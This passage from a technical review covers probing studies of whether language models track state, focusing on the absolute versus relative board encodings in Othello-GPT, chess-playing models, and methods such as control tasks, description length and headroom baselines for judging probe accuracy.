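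*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also reports a subspace for bindings that keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled. The subspace's position in activation space varies between contexts, so a probe fitted to one context may need a shift before it works on another.

### Updating the state or assembling it on demand

Feng and colleagues use stories in which nothing changes, and they leave changing states to future work. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the easiest kind of state tracking, because no fact is overwritten and the model only has to retrieve it. The next kind involves updates that set a new value regardless of the old one. In the harder kinds, the result of an update depends on the current state, as when someone pours one beaker into another.

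Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested directly whether models keep a running state. Their texts place objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move some objects, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models were of the now usual kind, in which the activation at a word depends only on that word and earlier ones, unlike in the encoders of BART and T5. A model that updates its state as it processes the text should therefore represent the contents of every box by the final word, whichever box the sentence names.

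Tang and colleagues trained one set of linear probes on the final word's activation to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether it was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (chance is about 12%), while the second reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). Probes at the end of each instruction also failed to recover the updated contents of the affected boxes. Earlier states of the box did not appear in earlier layers, where they would appear if the model replayed the changes one by one. The model may still keep a nonlinear or widely distributed record that the probes missed, but the overall pattern suggests that it assembles the answer from the text once the relevant box is specified.

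The way these models handle removal supports this. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the activation at "jar" contains a signal that makes the model less likely to name the jar, whichever box the final sentence is about. When Tang and colleagues used a probe to erase this signal, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. In the original texts each object exists only once, so suppressing a removed object for every box gives the right answer, and a probe for the contents of the box would also score well.

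Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail if two boxes each held a pill and only one pill was removed. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the other pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When an object was removed and later put back, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B only 1%. The larger model evidently has some way to take the order of events into account.

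Models can learn to compute a complete state at every step if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. The models' first layers combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the next layers combined the pairs into fours, and so on, rather than updating the order one step at a time. Eight rearrangements would take three rounds of combining, and 100 would take seven. An activation in the early layers therefore holds the net effect of the last few rearrangements, and a probe for the current order fails on long sequences until the later layers.

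Some of the models also used a shortcut: they first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. A linear probe could read this from the early layers of those models, but in the others it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which method a model learned, so two models with the same architecture and task can give opposite results for the same probe.

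Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models had little need for either, because each instruction names the object it affects and the model can look the name up later.

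## Reading the board in Othello and chess models

A model that answers questions about boxes can often look up the object named in a sentence. Lookup is less useful in Othello, because a move can turn over discs on squares that are not named in the move. Board games are also easier to label. A short program can compute the exact position after every move, whereas Li, Nye and Andreas had to train a second model to estimate what a TextWorld player could know.

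### Board tracking inferred from chess moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers on lists of chess moves and tested their board tracking without fitting a probe. Their notation gives a piece's starting and ending squares, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Each square has its own token, so a prompt can stop halfway through a move. Given a game followed by "f1", the model has to predict where the piece on f1 goes. If that piece is a white bishop, g1 is wrong because no bishop can move there from f1, and g2 is wrong if a white pawn stands there.

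The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games that were not in the training data. After training on 200,000 games, the model's top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for another piece that could have moved. After training on 15,000 games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%.

These predictions depend on both the rules of movement and the positions of the pieces. To test location separately, Toshniwal and colleagues added a letter for the piece type to 15% of the training moves. They could then give the model a game followed by "N" and check whether it predicted the square of a knight that could move. For piece types other than the one moved next in the game, the model was right 99.6% of the time.

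This is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the position, but it doesn't show how. A model could find a knight by following its moves from its home square, without representing the rest of the board. One result suggests that the models go back to earlier moves. Their predictions got worse when they could attend only to the latest 50 tokens, even though a chess position contains nearly everything that determines the legal moves. With 50,000 training games, the share of predictions that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

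### Othello-GPT and the absolute encoding

Li and colleagues took up the question that Toshniwal and colleagues had left open by looking inside the network. They trained the main version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another version on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. The main version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

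"Emergent World Representations" tested for memorisation by removing every game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and training a new network on 20 million of the others. On the C5 games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time. It cannot have memorised these games, because they were not in its training data, though some of the same positions arise from other openings.

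Checking only whether the top prediction is legal can overstate how well the network follows the rules, because it ignores the probability assigned to every other move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability of all illegal moves. This total rose as games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58, so the network follows the rules well but not perfectly.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes in the absolute encoding, which labels each square black, white or empty. The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer:

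p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
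| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes never got below 20% error, and training the network lowered their best error by only about six points. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but hardly helped on the untrained one. Most of the nonlinear probe's success must therefore depend on what the network learned, rather than on whatever an untrained network preserves of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

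This left room for doubt. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the sceptic's view with a climate model. The sceptic would not say that the model understands jet streams, even though its output contains them.

### Mine and yours

Nanda found the linear form in a weekend project, described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was. In both cases, the player to move has a disc on E2 and the opponent has one on D1. If the next square on that diagonal is empty, the player can legally move there.

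Nanda then trained one probe only on Black's turns and another only on White's. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's after its colour labels were swapped.

Nanda and colleagues labelled each square relative to the player to move. A square is "mine" if it holds that player's disc, "yours" if it holds the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise. A single linear probe can then be fitted to both players' turns, and these labels raised its accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

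| Point in the stream | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| x1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The rows stand for successive points in the residual stream, but the same row label seems to refer to different points in the relative and absolute columns. In the relative column, x0 must come after the first layer, because the vector entering that layer reflects only the latest move and its place in the sequence, which is too little information to recover 90.9% of the board. In the absolute columns, x0 seems to come before the first layer, since 62.2% is about what guessing the most likely state of each square at each move would give. This mismatch does not affect the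 peak scores. Hazineh and colleagues found the same gap between encodings in an eight-layer network they trained themselves, where accuracy was 75% to 76% at every layer in the absolute encoding and rose from 90.8% to 99.5% in the relative one.

With an accuracy of 99.6% per square, a probe would get all 64 squares right in about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴) if errors were independent. But errors are more common near the end of games, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not need a perfect board then, or may struggle to compute one. The labels could also account for part of the drop in accuracy. They assign "mine" and "yours" by whether the number of moves is odd or even. A pass leaves no token in the list of moves, so after a pass the labels no longer match the player to move.

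Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms, peaked at 97%.

OthelloGPT may contain only one linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a probe at layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the two directions the probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left, its accuracy was only 33%. Always answering "empty" should score higher than that, so either the score weights the three classes equally or the new probe was poorly fitted. In either case, a second copy that was easy to read should have produced a much higher score.

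### Why absolute colour defeats a linear probe

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc is then

c = m × s

where +1 means black and −1 means white. There are four cases.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | m | s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
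| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

This is the exclusive-or pattern again. If the activation contains m and s along separate directions and the four cases are equally common, a linear probe minimises the usual loss by giving each colour a probability of one half.

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units for this:

ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s)

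The sum is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues learned to combine m and s in some similar way. If so, the network did the hard part, which was computing who owns each disc after all the flips, and the probe then combined m and s.

The same reasoning predicts roughly how well a linear probe should do in the absolute encoding. None of the papers makes this calculation, so it is only a rough estimate. Empty squares are easy to identify: a linear probe by Nanda and colleagues separated them from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Suppose a probe gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of every disc. If 53% of squares are empty, as the baseline that Li and colleagues report would imply, its accuracy is

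0.53 + 0.47/2 = 0.765

The true share of empty squares is probably lower. A game starts with 60 empty squares and each move fills one, so over the first 59 moves of a full-length game an average of 30 squares out of 64 are empty, or 46.9%. The published figure of 52.95% may be the error rate of always answering "empty" and not its accuracy, since Li and colleagues give it in a passage about error rates, although a footnote of theirs treats it as accuracy. With 46.9%, the estimate becomes

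0.469 + 0.531/2 = 0.734

The measured accuracies are close to this range, at about 75% for Nanda and colleagues, 75% to 76% for Hazineh and colleagues, and 74% for Garg. Li and colleagues' best linear probe did somewhat better, at 79.6%. A probe can do slightly better than guessing colours at random, because many discs still have the colour of the player who placed them, and Garg finds that this alone predicts the board fairly well. Even so, most of the absolute probe's score seems to come from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

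### How the labels decide the verdict

The absolute labels (black or white) and the relative labels (mine or yours) contain the same information, since either set can be worked out from the other and the player to move. Both studies also used the same network and activations. Yet the network seemed to have no linear representation of the board when probed with absolute labels, and relative labels revealed one. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the natural categories for someone watching a game, but the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Swapping the colour of every disc would swap the two players' legal moves, so a network that works with mine and yours can apply the same computation on every turn.

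The choice of positions to pool matters as much as the choice of labels. Absolute labels (black or white) work well if the probe is used only on Black's turns, because black pieces then always belong to the player to move, but they fail when one probe has to cover both players' turns.

Nanda and colleagues give a more general example. Suppose a network that computes gravitational force contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity the force depends on. Nothing in the network determines which of the two quantities is the natural one.

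The new labels came from the behaviour of neurons, and the accuracy held on 1,000 separate games. When the verdict depends on the labels, a researcher could keep trying new ones until a probe succeeds, but this evidence means that is not a serious concern here. Nanda also reports that Chris Olah, another researcher on the internals of networks, had predicted before the result that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

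The linear probe failed in the absolute encoding, but this was still good evidence that the network has no consistent direction for "black" on a given square, since the probe would have found one.

### Chess boards and player skill

Li and colleagues' probes did much worse on the network trained on championship games, which could mean that networks learn to represent the board accurately only from random play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small, and trained two models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models read games one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so they also had to learn which characters form a move.

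The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen checked 100 of the model's games, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

Each square of a chessboard is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in either colour, so the probe for each square has the same form as a linear Othello probe but with 13 classes instead of three. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the models had been trained on. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent at the best layer of each model.

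| Model | State of a square | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0 | 70.2 |

At 99.6%, the probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. The scores with random weights are high partly because at least half of a chessboard is always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The results show that a model trained on human games can learn a representation of the board that a linear probe reads almost perfectly. They fit the explanation that championship Othello had too few games, but do not prove it, because chess and Othello also differ in other ways.

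Board state is probably easier to compute in chess than in Othello. Nanda points out that chess pieces cannot change colour, and that a model can find a piece by looking up the last move that mentions it. A score of 99.6% in chess may therefore require much less computation than the same score in Othello. The chess probes also cannot show whether the models encode pieces by colour or relative to the player to move, because Karvonen followed the Othello work in fitting separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. On White's moves, for example, "white pawn" and "my pawn" are the same label.

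Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model, while the larger model reached similar accuracy only at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen had thought it most efficient for a network to compute the board as early as possible and leave the remaining layers for choosing a move. The larger model instead computed the board over twice as many layers, and eventually represented it more accurately than the smaller model did.

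The other probe in the table predicts the skill of the player with the white pieces, which is not part of any board position. Lichess records each player's skill as an Elo rating, a number based on results against other rated players. Karvonen first fitted a regression to this rating, using activations from turns 25 to 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random weights. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor predictor could not be far off. Karvonen therefore switched to separating players below 1550 from players above 2050, which gave the scores in the table.

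Estimating skill would help a model predict human moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves. But skill probes scored about 70% even on networks with random weights, so much of the difference can be read without training the model. The probe might also be detecting blunders or choice of opening instead of a general estimate of skill. Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, unlike the board. The skill probes also improved with depth in the networks with random weights, which Karvonen could not explain.

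Karvonen then edited the decoded board and skill, with some success. However, Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, fitted 13-class linear probes to 24 other chess models and found that the decoded board played no causal role in most of them.

### Other architectures and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They object that the earlier probes can pick up spurious correlations, and that they don't show how information is arranged across the whole model and therefore miss properties such as the spatial relations between squares.

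The objection about correlations applies only weakly to the relative probe, because little besides the board itself would predict every square in random games with 99.6% accuracy. The other two objections are fair. The probe has separate weights for each square, so accurate predictions for C4 and C5 do not show that the network represents them as neighbours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) partly addresses this problem with probes that represent squares and owners as separate concepts.

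Yuan and Søgaard compare models with each other instead of fitting a probe. Suppose F₁ and F₂ hold the last-layer activations of two models for the same games. They look for a linear map W that makes

‖WF₁ − F₂‖

as small as possible, then measure the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and those of the second model. In the supervised version, they fit W to pairs of activations for the same move in 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, W gets no pairs. A second network learns to tell the two models' activations apart, while W changes to make that harder, and a further step refines the result. The similarities ranged from 69% to 93% with supervision and from 73% to 97% without it.

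Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It suggests that different architectures arrive at similar activations, but not that those activations represent a board. Two models could match because both encode the moves played, or just the number of moves. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal top predictions 27% to 38% of the time. High similarity between models that play this badly is more likely to come from something simpler than from an accurate representation of the board. Running the same comparison on networks with random weights would help to settle this.

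The results on legal moves are a clearer replication. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not it had first been trained on ordinary text. With less data, prior training on text often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate on random games rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Two separate predictions with an error rate below 0.1% each should fail less than 0.2% of the time, so the two-move task must add some difficulty that the one-move test does not measure.

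Networks trained under different rules provide more direct evidence that the relative encoding is not peculiar to one network. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two variants of Othello. In one, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it captures. In the other, captured discs leave the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Linear probes could read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in both variants and in the standard game.

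Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on two games at once. In one pair, both games were standard Othello, but the second used scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the two games were no more similar than random directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a rotation that aligned the two sets, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The arrangement of the board directions therefore depends on the game and hardly at all on which token stands for which square.

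Decoding the board accurately at each move does not show that a network has learned the rules that lead from one position to the next, so Cao and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for the rules. Linear probes on its activations could tell legal moves from illegal ones. They could also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that capture nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player. As with the board, this shows that the information can be decoded, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

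### From games to language

Researchers could correct the Othello labels because they knew the true board exactly. A perfect score was possible, so a linear accuracy of 75% looked like a failure, and the 99.6% reached with the new labels left little doubt that they were right. Games also let researchers generate millions of examples, check every predicted move against the rules, and change the rules to see what else changes. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) presents a benchmark of 10 million games that tests whether different architectures can track a chess position exactly.

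The same features make it risky to generalise from games to language. Othello-GPT has only one task, and the board state is enough to perform it perfectly. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, or two for each square, which is a large share for one representation. A language model has to predict text on every subject, so training may not favour such a detailed record of any one situation when a method that uses less capacity works almost as well. Nanda concludes that Othello-GPT proves that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in language models.

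Some evidence comes from language models without game-specific training. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) reports fitting 737 linear probes for the state of a chess game to the activations of Qwen and Mistral models, and concludes that such models learn a representation of chess from their ordinary training. Chess has an exact board, but for most text, researchers have no complete list of what is true in the described situation and no equivalent of the relative encoding to try when a probe fails. When a linear probe recovers only part of a story's state, as it did with the beakers in Alchemy, the missing part may be absent from the activations, or the labels may divide up the situation differently from the model's representation.

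## Baselines and control tasks for probe accuracy

For most properties other than an Othello board, researchers do not know the best possible score, so they have to judge a probe against a baseline. Choosing one is not straightforward, since even in Othello two research groups got very different results from what seems to be the same baseline.

### Networks with random weights

Researchers build a randomised baseline by running the same inputs through the same architecture with untrained weights, then fitting the same kind of probe to the same labels. Any information this probe can decode does not depend on training. The comparison helps researchers avoid mistaking traces of the input, which survive in almost any network, for something the network learned.

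In the absolute encoding, Li and colleagues' linear probes got 26.7% to 28.9% of squares wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT, compared with 20.4% to 23.1% on the one trained on random games. The probes do this well on the untrained network because its random layers scramble the list of moves without erasing it. Li and colleagues also plotted the probe's weights for each square as points in space, and the points formed a jumbled version of the board even for the untrained network.

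Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a randomised network. This is close to random guessing among three states and worse than always answering "empty", which, according to Garg, is right about 46% of the time in random games. Nanda and colleagues do not explain their low figure. The most likely cause is a poorly fitted probe, since a well-fitted one could at least learn to answer "empty" every time.

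The choice between these baselines matters for the absolute encoding, where a linear probe on the trained network gets about 75% of squares right. That is at least 38 points better than on Nanda and colleagues' randomised network, but less than two points better than on Li and colleagues', where the best linear probe got 73.3% right. In the relative encoding, the probe on the trained network gets 99.6% right, far above both baselines, so the main finding of Nanda and colleagues does not depend on their baseline. But beating a random network means little unless the researchers also report how well they fitted the probe to it.

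Even a well-fitted baseline doesn't rule out the possibility that training made the input easier to read without making the network compute the property. For example, a trained network might collect all the moves in one activation, and a probe could then predict the colour of each disc from which player placed it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with tasks whose correct answers are arbitrary. Their main example is part of speech, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other tags. The control has four steps:

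1. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, keeping common tags common.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

If "cat" happens to get the tag for adverbs, the probe has to recognise "cat" in the activation and memorise its tag, because knowledge of grammar does not help. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

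| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear ones are much better at memorising, so their extra 0.1 points may come from the probe and not from ELMo. On a second task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Using fewer hidden units made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum made it much more selective,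 but even this linear probe memorised the arbitrary tags well enough to get 71% of words right.

Pimentel and colleagues object that pure memorisation is the best possible way to solve a control task. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the control lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Its method obtains the tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The language model could itself contribute to success on the control, because its activations encode which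 word is present and the arbitrary tag depends only on the word.

Selectivity measures how easily a probe can recognise and memorise some unit, so researchers have to choose the right unit. For Abdou and colleagues' linear map, it was the colour word, not the chip. In Othello, few positions recur after the opening, so random labels for whole positions would be useless because no probe could carry them over to new games. Jin and Rinard avoided arbitrary labels by changing what the robot's commands mean.

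*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that randomise labels in different ways. The researchers copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The first control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among individual activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they must have used something besides position. The average margin was 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

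### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy takes no account of how much data or how complicated a probe it took to reach the score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine all of this in one number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of training one:

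1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, which is about as large as everything sent before it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it from the first few blocks, and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and arbitrary tags, using a probe with two hidden layers.

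| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and arbitrary tags differ by less than six points, but the arbitrary tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Averaged over the 950,028 training words, the arbitrary tags take about 0.56 bits each and the real ones 0.10, compared with 5.49 bits without a probe. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary tags, so its selectivity is negative. But the real tags take only slightly more than half as many bits as the arbitrary ones, which shows that they follow a simpler pattern.

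Voita and Titov also tried sending the probe itself, with each weight only as precise as necessary. This gave similar totals, and the probe for real tags was much smaller than the one for arbitrary tags. The description lengths were stable across ten probe designs, so researchers do not have to search for a selective design. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this method.

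Selectivity and description length favour different ELMo layers for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate at layer 2 than at layer 1 (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Description length favours layer 1, where the real tags take 96 kilobits, compared with 115 at layer 2. Arbitrary tags were harder to memorise at layer 2, probably because word identity is less accessible there. This raised selectivity even though the real tags were no easier to read. Description length is therefore the better guide for this question, but it is also limited, because a simple pattern between activations and labels need not involve the property the labels are named after.

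### Separating correlated concepts

A probe may succeed by reading a different property that usually accompanies the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe might only be recognising words.

Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and three colleagues introduced in 2021, separates the two by training two probes. One gets only a baseline B, such as the network's stored vector for the word. The other gets B and the activation H together. The result is the difference in the uncertainty that remains about the label Y:

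I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

As before, V is the set of allowed predictors. For a regression, the method measures how much more variance the second probe explains.

The second probe needs both inputs because a layer can add information about context while losing information about the word. Suppose a probe on word vectors gets 90% of categories right, a probe on a later layer gets 88%, and a probe on both gets 97%. The later layer supplies the context needed for ambiguous words, but comparing only the first two scores would suggest that it adds nothing. Garg recounts that the original experiments found that deeper layers of language models add more than separate comparisons had suggested.

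Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of the probe by fitting a regression that predicts the activations from features, including word vectors and grammatical labels. They then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. In their text and speech models, grammatical features and word vectors each contributed information that the other did not. The method also measures different properties on one scale, which ordinary probes do not. For example, probes of the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores do not show which property accounts for more of the activations.

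### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a baseline, but not how much there was to add. Garg's framework includes both. The researcher first chooses some restricted information O, such as simple features of the input, while I stands for the full input. For a numerical target T, the definitions are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)
ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)
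U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E denotes the average. The floor is therefore the best possible R² from the restricted information, and the ceiling is the best possible R² from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers. For categorical targets, accuracy replaces R².

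Headroom can disappear because the floor rises, which happens if the target depends only on O. In Othello, this would happen if every test position came immediately after the first move, when only one disc has flipped. Headroom can also disappear because the ceiling falls, which happens if the input no longer reveals what the target depends on. In both cases, a probe score is weak evidence of what the network computes.

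Garg tested the framework on transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², but the true effects also differ between studies by a hidden variance τ². The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how much the estimates disagree. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights, and O consisted of the sampling variances alone. When Garg switched to data in which sampling variance dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks as if the network's representation had got worse. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09:

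before: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78
after: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The network recovered about the same share of what was available, even though the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Conditional probing alone would therefore have been misleading.

### How much of the Othello board follows from who placed each disc

For Othello, Garg built three floors for probe accuracy from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulates flips. The first uses only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

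Garg used 1,000 random games and eight positions from each, and kept the games for training, choosing a layer and final testing separate. In the absolute encoding (black, white or empty), a linear probe got 74.5% of squares right. Knowing who placed each disc was already enough for about 80%, so

U = (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.28

or −0.30 before rounding. In the relative encoding (mine, yours or empty), the floor is almost the same, but the linear probe got 98.6% right:

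U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93

or 0.92 before rounding. The table shows how much the choice of floor matters.

| Information in the floor | Floor, absolute | U, absolute | Floor, relative | U, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

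When the absolute encoding is used, the linear probe seems to recover a third of the gap between the weakest baseline and perfect accuracy, but it recovers none of the gap above the strongest baseline. The result for the relative encoding hardly changes with the choice of baseline. Approximating flips with rules of thumb could produce a stronger baseline, but it would have to be much stronger to explain the relative encoding's score of 98.6%.

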